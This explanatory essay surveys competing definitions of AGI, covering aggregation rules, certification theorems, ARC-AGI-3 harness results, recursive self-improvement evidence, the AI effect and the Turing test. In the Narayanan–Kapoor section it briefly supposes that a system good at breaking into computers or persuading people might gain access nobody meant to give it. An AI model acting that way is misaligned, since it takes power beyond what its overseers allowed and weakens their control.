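The strongest ability reaches the bar after one year, the middle one (the median) after three, and the weakest after six. The average reaches it after 3.5 years, when the scores are 100, 85 and 55. No score jumps at any point, and nobody disputes the scores or the height of the bar, yet the date of "arrival" varies by five years depending on the rule for combining the scores.

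Moving the bar matters less here. Raising it from 80 to 90 delays arrival by one year under three of the rules and by a year and a half under the average. The maximum score of 100 also delays the average, which would otherwise reach 80 after three years and four months, because the strongest ability can't raise the average any further once it reaches 100. A benchmark on which systems already score close to full marks slows the rise of a real average in the same way.

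People in the current dispute apply similar rules. Mollick's "Jagged AGI" requires superhuman ability in enough areas to matter, which is close to judging a system by its strongest abilities. Chen and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* that AGI exists, require breadth but allow particular weaknesses, so their rule is nearer the middle. Walsh judges GPT-6 Astra by its weakest ability, looking for things that a child can do and it cannot. A supervaluationist who accepted all four rules in the example would say that the example's system is definitely not AGI before year 1, is definitely AGI from year 6, and is not definitely either in between.

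The same system could still have a sudden effect. An employer whose work requires all three abilities at 80 would have no use for it during five years of steady progress, then could hand over the whole job in year 6. An employer who needs only the strongest ability would have started using it in year 1. When AI becomes useful therefore depends on the job as well as the system.

### Can anyone certify AGI?

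*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the point about rules and draws a much stronger conclusion from it. It defines AGI as a relation, AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), in which an agent A counts as AGI only relative to a set of tasks T, a distribution μ that fixes how often each task comes up, a measure of performance Π, and a budget B of computing power, memory, time and tools. One theorem shows that if μ can be any distribution, the agent's lowest possible average score is its score on its worst task. In the example above, AGI arrives in year 6 if all the weight is on the weakest ability, and in year 1 if it is all on the strongest.

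This part of the argument is sound and useful. Someone who announces AGI without naming the tasks and their weights has left out details that can change whether AGI has arrived by their definition. The budget matters too, since Astra's score on the same games depended heavily on its harness. But a forecaster can specify the tasks, so Majumdar's claim that predicting a date for AGI is a "category error" does not follow.

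Majumdar's stronger claim is that no computable procedure can certify AGI. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s about properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code looks. The theorem shows that no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the program has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do.

A perfect AGI certifier cannot exist, because it could be used to determine whether any program eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do that. For any program P, one can write a new program that runs P and, once P finishes, behaves like some known AGI. The new program is an AGI if P eventually stops, and does nothing useful if P runs for ever. The certifier's result for the new program would therefore show whether P stops.

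The same reasoning, applied to "sorts every list correctly" instead of "is an AGI", shows that no procedure can certify all sorting programs. Yet programmers test sorting programs every day and have mathematical proofs that some are correct. They can do this because they need an answer about one program, not every possible one, and they accept "we could not tell" as a result. If Rice's theorem ruled out testing a particular system for AGI, it would also rule out ordinary software testing.

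The proof also has a gap, because it relies on programs that may run forever, while Majumdar's definition gives every agent a limited budget. If an agent must respond within a million steps, a certifier can run it for a million steps and look at the response. If the list of tasks is finite, a computer could in principle check them all, though it might take extremely long.

Another of Majumdar's theorems is about learning from samples, which is closer to what evaluators do. It holds that no finite set of observed tasks can settle whether an agent is AGI for every possible mix of tasks. The proof compares a mix on which the agent never fails with one on which it fails more often than the standard allows. The proof does not work if the standard tolerates some failures, because a large enough sample will then distinguish the two mixes. If a system fails on 1% of tasks, for instance, 300 tasks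 drawn at random will expose at least one failure about 95% of the time. A sample cannot reliably separate a failure rate just below the limit from one just above it, but factories that test light bulbs accept the same limitation. The harder problem for AGI is getting a fair sample, because nobody has agreed on the full set of tasks from which to draw it.

### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

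The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put less weight on definitions. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published on AI Snake Oil in May 2025 during the debate over o3, they grant that it "isn't crazy" to call o3 AGI, but ask why AGI's arrival isn't obvious if it is such a momentous achievement.

Narayanan and Kapoor begin with what makes something a milestone. The Manhattan Project had one because an atomic explosion is impossible to miss and because the bomb had immediate consequences, first for the war and then for the world order. They argue that AGI has neither feature. This is a fair but demanding test of the way executives talk about AGI, because an event can be important without being obvious or having immediate consequences.

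They also argue that nobody could observe the arrival of AGI. Some definitions depend on effects, such as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. No laboratory test can reveal those effects, because they depend partly on laws and workplaces. For example, an AI cannot do the whole job of a medical researcher if society does not let it run experiments on people. Other definitions require humanlike understanding, which is hard to observe. Most definitions rely on behaviour in tests, but companies can train systems to pass tests without making them useful. Later declarations support this argument, since experts with access to the same models and scores still disagreed about o3 in 2025 and Astra in 2026.

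The central premise is that economic effects follow adoption rather than invention. A company has to build a product around a model, train its staff and reorganise its work, while governments adjust the law. This took decades with electricity, computing and the internet. By Narayanan and Kapoor's account, growth averaged less than 3% a year even during the Industrial Revolution, and was remarkable because it lasted. At 2% a year, an economy grows about sevenfold in a century without an unusual jump in any single year. On the same premise, they doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others, because knowledge of how to build models spreads within months, while learning to use them well takes far longer.

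History supports this premise for the economy as a whole, but adoption is faster in some parts of it than in others. The AI-assisted proofs of November 2026 affected mathematics without departments having to reorganise first, because a proof is useful as soon as somebody can check it. The delay is shortest inside an AI company, which can immediately use a new model to help develop the next one.

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that there is a level of ability at which humans must lose control of AI. They distinguish capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which depends on what people allow the system to do. Proving theorems is a capability, while permission to order materials or direct staff is power, and people can withhold that permission however capable the system is. They expect businesses to have good reasons to do so, backed up by regulation. The distinction is useful but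 less clear for some abilities, since a system that is good at breaking into computers or persuading people might obtain access that nobody meant to give it.

They conclude that a company's declaration of AGI should not change anyone's plans, and that people can meaningfully call a system AGI only after seeing its effects. Contracts that mention AGI, such as the one Microsoft and OpenAI then had, are an exception to the first conclusion. If the second is right, any announcement of AGI on launch day would be premature, however good the system.

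### Recursive self-improvement

A critic of Narayanan and Kapoor can accept nearly all of this and still expect a sharp break caused by recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces its more capable successors. Good's "intelligence explosion" is the extreme case. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they could be wrong to doubt this, and that unbounded speed-ups in AI methods could bring some discontinuities even if most of the economy adapts slowly. They want early warning systems for recursive self-improvement, which they say is a different threshold from AGI because either could come well before the other.

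Whether self-improvement produces a break depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose that AI's research ability doubles in 12 months. If the more capable AI makes the next doubling take 6 months, the one after that 3, and so on, then any number of doublings would fit within two years of the start, until some physical limit intervened. If the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them, the doublings might take 12 months, then 18, then 27, and progress would slow even though AI was doing the research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks of this kind, such as the cost of computing power, the need for data that can only come from the real world, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas.

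The evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant speed-up in the laboratory's own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI was writing most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, but the Argon model scored above the trend, which the company put down to more computing power and organisational investment.

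Weeks later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, in an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The interview describes AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, which is much weaker than AI doing the research by itself. The two statements could both be true, because such help could account for a large share of the work while overall progress stayed on trend, if the remaining problems were getting harder. Kavukcuoglu was also judging his own company, whereas the October report is based on measurements.

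The best evidence for an acceleration concerns Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and a guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That implies that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. METR would not have been surprised by a total anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the old rate. If AI's share is still 80%, its contribution would be between about 1.2 and 2.4 times.

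Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which published the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, calculate that a pace of 1.7 times is five months ahead of that scenario. They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This threshold is still a choice, but unlike most definitions of AGI, it marks a point where AI should be speeding up AI research considerably.

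The forecast changed quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had reported that their dates had hardly moved. One of their main methods extrapolates from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, but they had also acknowledged that nobody knew what length would correspond to an AI that could replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite length would. They came to prefer a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers, which extrapolates from the time the gain takes to double. A speed-up of 1.5 times is a gain of 0.5, so the speed-up becomes 2 times after one doubling of the gain and 3 times after two. The method assumes that the doublings will continue, which is close to the question in dispute.

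Google's steady index and METR's estimate for Anthropic could both be right, because they describe different companies and measure progress in different ways. Neither shows an intelligence explosion. If AI raised the pace of research to 1.7 times the old rate and it stayed there, progress would be faster but would not keep accelerating. Repeated measurements showing that the speed-up kept growing would be much stronger evidence of an explosion. Sarma and colleagues therefore want AI companies to track how much of their research AI is doing, and suggest that forecasters who expect a slow arrival should revise their assumptions if the share passes 50%.

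If the speed-up did keep growing, the choice between definitions of AGI would also matter less. In the example of the three abilities, the most lenient rule and the strictest give dates five years apart because each ability gains 10 points a year. If each gained 100 points a year, the dates would be six months apart.

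## How AGI is defined, and how one model fares under each definition

Most serious definitions of AGI measure one of four things: how much valuable work a system can do, how it ranks against human performers, how it scores on tests of human mental abilities, or how efficiently it learns something new. A system can do well on one measure and badly on another. GPT-6 Astra is a good test case because Brockman and Huang both made their AGI declarations about it, and OpenAI and outside testers have published many results for it.

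### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as a system that works largely on its own and does better than people at more than half of economically valuable work. OpenAI did not specify whether to measure that half in jobs, hours or wages, or whether physical work counts. If physical work counts, a system that did every desk job perfectly might still fall short until it could also run robots that cook, build and nurse.

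Small differences in wording change which systems count as AGI. Sarma and colleagues count systems that can do most economically valuable work "at or above human level", so matching humans is enough, and they emphasize performance rather than autonomy. Google's definition, which Fletcher and Khan quote, is "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". It leaves out physical work and economic value. An AI that matched people at every desk job but needed constant direction would be AGI under Google's definition and not under OpenAI's.

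The economic approach measures something that people outside AI research care about, but Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to it: no benchmark can show that employers have handed over most of their work. (Microsoft and OpenAI's contract moved further still from ability when it used profits as the standard.)

### Levels of performance and breadth

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the yes-or-no question with a grid. One axis separates narrow systems from general ones. The other has a level for no AI and five levels of performance:

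- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models of 2023 as "Emerging AGI". Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that they thought "Competent AGI" best matched most earlier ideas of AGI, and that no public system had reached it. Evaluators can use the grid to show progress without picking a single moment of arrival, but they still have to decide which tasks count.

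DeepMind's next attempt, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides human cognition into ten faculties to test. Eight are basic: perception, generating outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions such as planning, and metacognition, which means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

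Evaluators would give a system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and some should be easy for people but hard for machines. A representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The evaluators could then calculate what percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample on each one. Even if a system reached the 99th percentile on all ten, Burnell and colleagues would want to examine it further before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

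Burnell and colleagues have so far drawn profiles only for three hypothetical systems, because they consider the existing tests inadequate, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. If a system lags behind people in even one faculty, they take that as clear proof that it cannot match the generality of human intelligence, though they admit that nobody yet knows how much a given weakness would matter in real work.

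### Tests made for people

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores real models. It defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus, the critic of several AGI declarations, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. They score models on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Researchers built that theory from a century of statistics on mental tests, and it shaped most of the intelligence tests that psychologists now give to individuals.

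| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The scores for each ability are added together, but only a total of 100 counts as AGI, so a system needs full marks on every ability. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none for long-term memory storage would score 90, which sounds close to AGI, but it could not recall a conversation from the day before.

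Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to use equal weights, to favour breadth, so reacting quickly counts for as much as reasoning. Mathematics stops at calculus, and GPT-5 already had full marks for it, so the research proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 could not add any points. The scale leaves out such work because it is meant to measure what educated people can commonly do. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate.

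A test made for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes using a score to describe how a system did on certain tests from using it to predict how the system will do elsewhere, which requires separate evidence from tasks outside the test. In one case the paper cites, ranking language models by their scores on human psychometric tests did not reproduce their ranking by behaviour on matching tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. Sexism and racism are attitudes, so this is a reason for caution about borrowing human tests, but it does not refute a scale of abilities. Still, GPT-5's score of 57 describes its results on one set of tests and does not show that it can do 57% of what an educated adult can do.

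### What psychologists mean by "general"

In psychology, "general intelligence" refers to the positive correlation between people's scores on different kinds of mental tests. Charles Spearman observed this correlation in 1904 and proposed a single underlying variable, *g*, to explain it. Most people who argue about AGI instead have in mind having many abilities.

David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute looked for a similar pattern in AI. For *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, he treated language models as test-takers and benchmarks as the tests, and collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. He then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. For the 19 models with results on all five core benchmarks, one combination accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with the usual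 40–60% for people.

Krakauer also split the models by release period, using four benchmarks. The share was 92% for models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for those released in the next six months, and 64% after that, when developers began to release models that reason at length before answering. A second dimension seemed to be emerging, ranging from searching deeply for a solution to recalling a wide range of facts.

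The high early share is better supported than the later fall. The last group has only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor. With four models, the first component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. He acknowledges that the high early figures also have a simple explanation. Later models are better at everything, so scores on any two benchmarks rise together.

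The result also describes a group of models, so it can't show whether any one of them is generally intelligent. If every model had full marks on every benchmark, the scores would not vary and there would be no general factor. But if the fall is real, a single number summarized the differences between models better in 2023 than it does now, which is a reason to publish profiles of scores instead of totals.

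### Learning new skills

François Chollet, who had objected that benchmark scores measure only skill, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a more abstract measure in 2007, which they called universal intelligence: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols, an agent's score is

Υ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ)

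where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, V(μ) is the reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simple environments therefore count for more. One that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much. No program can calculate K for every environment, so in practice researchers have to approximate the score. It also has no threshold, so it cannot date the arrival of AGI.

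ARC Prize's definition sets a threshold by comparing AI with people, both in the skills they can acquire and in how efficiently they acquire them. In each ARC-AGI-3 game, the player has to explore, work out the rules, discover the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. A model that completes a level by long trial and error therefore scores worse than one that works out the rules quickly.

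At its highest reasoning setting, in the harness adapted to OpenAI's models, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average it used about half as many. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected that machines able to finish the games would still need to explore more than people.

Whether Astra learned "as efficiently as a human" depends on whether one counts actions or money. Astra took fewer actions than the typical tester, which means it needed less experience of the game, but it cost much more. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 a game, while the run in which Astra scored 99.9% cost $18,817, enough to pay testers for nearly 1,500 games.

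### Why one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

A game in ARC-AGI-3 takes many turns, and the information a model has on each turn depends on what the harness carries forward from earlier ones. OpenAI investigated this in July 2026, after its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

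OpenAI then kept the reasoning from turn to turn and summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public set of games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much text. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize defended its standard conditions as the fairer way to compare models, but by the time Astra came out, ARC Prize had decided to publish both kinds of score.

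The full set of results shows how much memory mattered:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising the reasoning setting above low helped a great deal in the standard harness but hardly at all in the adapted one, probably because Astra spent much of its effort in the standard harness redoing earlier reasoning. Preserved reasoning probably does not fully explain the gap between the harnesses, however. The gap was wider with reasoning set to "none", when there should have been little to preserve, than at the maximum setting, so keeping a fuller record of the game probably helped as well.

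The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two kinds of help in July and reached only 38.3%, though on a different set of games. But OpenAI's launch announcement did exaggerate the advance by comparing Astra's 99.9% in the adapted harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the official one. In ARC Prize's own harnesses without the special settings, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

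Either score is a reasonable measure of Astra. The adapted harness allows a fairer comparison with people, because human testers remember their earlier turns. Burnell and colleagues also prefer to test a whole system with its built-in tools, since that is what people will use, though they compare this to concluding that someone becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Astra failed ARC Prize's standard for a future AGI, which would have to solve the games with only the notes it chose to keep.

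The more a harness contributes, the harder it is to credit a milestone to one model. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the Strands harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. Strands ran this test itself, so the result is weaker evidence than a test by ARC Prize. If the score is right, a model released in July could already, with that harness, get a nearly perfect score on the test that made Astra famous in September.

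### The models before and after Astra

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the leading models earlier in 2026 scored very low on the benchmark, with 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Opus 5 held the record on 24 July with 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

After Astra, near-perfect scores became common among the top companies. By 20 November, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These scores probably come from adapted harnesses, since the entry for GPT-6 matches Astra's adapted score. Other developers remained far behind, with a DeepSeek model from October scoring 5.81%.

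ARC Prize warns that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and that warning applies to these models too. Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, a specific part of AGI. He suspects there will never be a single test for AGI because of the word "general".

### Astra's results under the other definitions

On 10 September, the AGI Society, which is linked to the field's main conference and journal, published a comparison of Astra with the proposed tests of general intelligence. The society concluded that no empirical test is generally accepted. One proposed test, from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Another, the Lovelace Test, requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it.

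The AGI Society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models for the Lovelace Test and Turing's imitation game. It noted that nobody had directly tested Astra on several of the other proposed dimensions, and it warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came out within days of the two declarations, but a more capable internal model had found the proof, which Astra helped to formalise and check.

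Astra's position under the main definitions is as follows.

| Definition | Requirement | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth, without perfection | Passes, as earlier models did |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform humans at most valuable work, autonomously | Not shown |
| "Competent AGI" in *Levels of AGI* | Match the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks | No published rating found |
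| Burnell and colleagues | No weakness against people in any of ten faculties | Not tested; many tests do not exist yet |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100 points out of 100 | No published score found |
| ARC Prize | Acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human | Near-perfect on one benchmark when adapted; falls short in the standard harness |

Plenty of test results bear on the economic definition, but none measures what share of the economy's work Astra can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use; 41.4% on AutomationBench, a professional benchmark on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 18.1%; and 40.9% on OpenAI's internal data science tasks. OpenAI's table compares Astra only with other models, so a reader can't tell whether an office worker would score above or below 72.6%.

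Astra did not lead on every measure in that table. On an index of overall performance by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, it scored 61.2, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. Anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its all-round performance has at least as much reason to call Fable 5.1 AGI, though nobody said that model began a new era.

Under the psychometric definition, the most important unknown is long-term memory storage, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only those two models on their website in August 2026. Astra has since gained an experimental feature in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, that lets it keep notes during long sessions and search earlier parts of the work. An evaluator would have to decide whether such notes count as memory or as part of the harness, which could change the score by up to 10 points.

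In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester expects AGI to arrive in four stages and considers that Astra has reached the first, "competent AGI". A system at this stage works effectively in a specific domain under close supervision, carries out related tasks over several days and notices gaps in its own knowledge. DeepMind also has a level called "competent AGI", but it is much harder to reach because it covers a wide range of tasks. A system that needs close supervision would also not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires high autonomy.

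### Can researchers do without a shared definition?

Aguilera Briones sorted the definitions into five families by what they count, and added the view that whether AGI has arrived has no useful yes-or-no answer. He scored each on five criteria for how well it could settle public disputes. He also examined who wrote the definition, who stands to gain from it, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it and who may revise it.

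He then tested a typical claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim succeeded only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on psychometrics, learning new skills, and a scale of capabilities. It remained undecided under the economic definition because nobody had shown that AI was replacing enough labour. The claim sounds stronger than it is because it uses the "well-educated adult" from Hendrycks and colleagues but covers only "many" tasks instead of their full range of abilities.

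Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored them alone, and he says others need to repeat the exercise before it can be considered validated. Some of his evidence is also out of date. He cites a best result of 24% on the private problems of an ARC competition in 2025, while GPT-6.2 has scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Better scores could change individual verdicts, but the definitions would still measure different things.

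Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the disagreement does harm. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), they argue that a shared name creates an illusion of consensus. Researchers, companies and governments who all say they are working towards AGI appear to have a common goal, so they may never discuss what their goal should be. They recommend setting multiple, more specific goals.

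A common reply is that fields often make progress without agreed definitions. Biologists study life without agreeing on what counts as alive. Psychologists have measured *g* for more than a century while disputing whether it is a real mental capacity or only a statistical summary, and their measurements still help predict how people do at work and in education.

The reply is convincing for research. ARC Prize can study how models learn unfamiliar games while Hendrycks and colleagues study memory, and neither needs the other's definition. But psychologists who disagree about what *g* is can still give the same person the same test and compare results, while people who disagree about AGI often have no test in common. They also use the term with investors and the public, not only with one another. When Huang wrote that AGI had arrived, each reader had to supply a definition, and the six in the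 table would have led to at least three different answers.

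## How the standard for AGI moves up, down and sideways

People can also change their definition of AGI after seeing the result, which is called moving the goalposts. A critic can ask for something harder once a machine has passed the old test, and a company that wants to announce success can settle for something easier.

Changing a standard after a result can also be right. If a school discovers that pupils who speak no French can pass its French exam by memorising a phrasebook, it should write a new exam, because the old one did not measure what the school thought it did. But the school has to apply that reason to everyone, so it must doubt last year's passes as well as this year's.

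### The AI effect

Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler made a remark that people usually quote as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler wrote in *CV*, a page on his website, that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". His version is about how people see themselves rather than the name of a research field. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do isn't intelligence.

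Once researchers solve a problem, people stop treating the solution as evidence of intelligence, which leaves the field with only its unsolved problems. Software that reads printed text or recognises speech was once central to AI, but most people now regard it as ordinary engineering. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, called this pattern an "odd paradox" in her book *Machines Who Think*, and it is now called the AI effect.

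The best-known example is chess. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics reasonably objected that it had won by brute force, without understanding the game. Deep Blue could do little besides play chess, so people who had taken chess as a sign of general intelligence had more reason to abandon that view than to credit the machine with general intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already written in 1988 that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform at adult level at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and movement.

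Tesler may be right about people's motives, but a critic who wants humans to stay special can still be right that chess is a poor test of intelligence. The AI effect becomes a fault when critics drop one test after another without saying what would satisfy them.

### The Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning.

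*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes an early version of the test, in which each judge talked for five minutes to one partner, either a person or a program. Judges thought GPT-4 was human 54% of the time and thought real people were human 67% of the time. Jones and Bergen counted this as a pass, although a stricter standard would have required GPT-4 to do as well as the people.

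Their next experiment, from 2025, met the stricter standard. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, each judge used a split screen to chat with a person and a program at the same time, then had to decide which was the person, so a perfect imitation would score about 50%. Nearly 500 undergraduates and online recruits took part. Conversations lasted five minutes, or fifteen in a separate replication. Some models received a "persona" prompt, which told them to play a human character with a particular writing style.

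| Program | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

Judges who met GPT-4.5 with its persona picked the wrong partner nearly three times out of four, so it easily beat Turing's prediction. Bergen responded that the result "forces us to rethink what it measures", and that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a program seems. Other scores support his view, though it could look like moving the goalposts. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge but scored half as high. ELIZA, which follows simple rules, scored slightly better than GPT-4o. Bergen said the models won by making the kinds of mistakes that people make, not by displaying their knowledge.

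Jones and Bergen had also raised this doubt in 2024, before GPT-4.5 passed, when they reported that style and social or emotional cues affected the result more than intelligence as traditionally understood. By the same reasoning, a program that fails the test may still be intelligent. Their finding also weakens part of the case that Chen and colleagues made in *Nature*, where they used GPT-4.5's 73% result as evidence of general intelligence.

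### How a standard can drift by accident

Tesler thought people had a motive for changing the standard. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found in seven experiments that a standard can also drift when nobody has anything to gain.

In one of them, 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots, each for half a second, and said whether each dot was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and at first half of them came from the blue end. For some students that share then fell in steps to 6%, and by the end they were calling dots blue that they would earlier have called not blue. Students who kept seeing equal numbers from each end hardly changed their answers.

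The shift happened even when Levari and colleagues warned students that blue dots would become rarer or asked them to answer consistently. Offering $10 to the five most consistent students reduced the shift but didn't remove it. More complex judgements shifted too. When threatening faces became rare, people saw more neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected more of the doubtful ones. In another experiment, with 22 students, Levari and colleagues raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50% for some of them. Those students became less willing to call a dot blue, while the rest hardly changed.

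That last result is the closest parallel to the AI effect. If machines do impressive things every week, people may stop counting a borderline feat as intelligent. The main result could also help explain why critics focus on small errors. As serious mistakes become rare, minor ones may start to look like proof that a system isn't intelligent. Either change would raise the standard for AGI.

Levari and colleagues did not study AI, so the comparison has limits. Their students made quick judgements in a single session, while people have argued about machine intelligence for decades and had time to write down their standards. Only one small experiment, about colour, tested what happens when examples become common. The students changed their minds mainly about colours in the middle of the range, so the effect would not explain why someone rejected a system that clearly met their own definition.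 Rarity can have the opposite effect too. People searching images for a rare target tend to miss it, as if their idea of the target had narrowed. The experiments show that people can shift a standard while trying to keep it fixed, so a shift alone is not evidence of bad faith.

### What Sam Altman has said

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has often lowered the standard for AGI or dismissed the term. At a New York Times event on 4 December 2024, he guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and would "matter much less". Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence* notes that he also said the safety concerns "don't come at the AGI moment", although OpenAI had warned in 2023 that AGI would bring serious risks. In The Verge, Alex Heath contrasted the remark with OpenAI's earlier promise that AGI could "elevate humanity".

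The New York Times (2024), in its notes on the interview, defined AGI as a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. It would be surprising if such a machine mattered little. Altman may have meant a weaker machine, which would lower the standard. Or he may have expected society to adapt slowly, which is a forecast about AGI's effects and doesn't change the standard.

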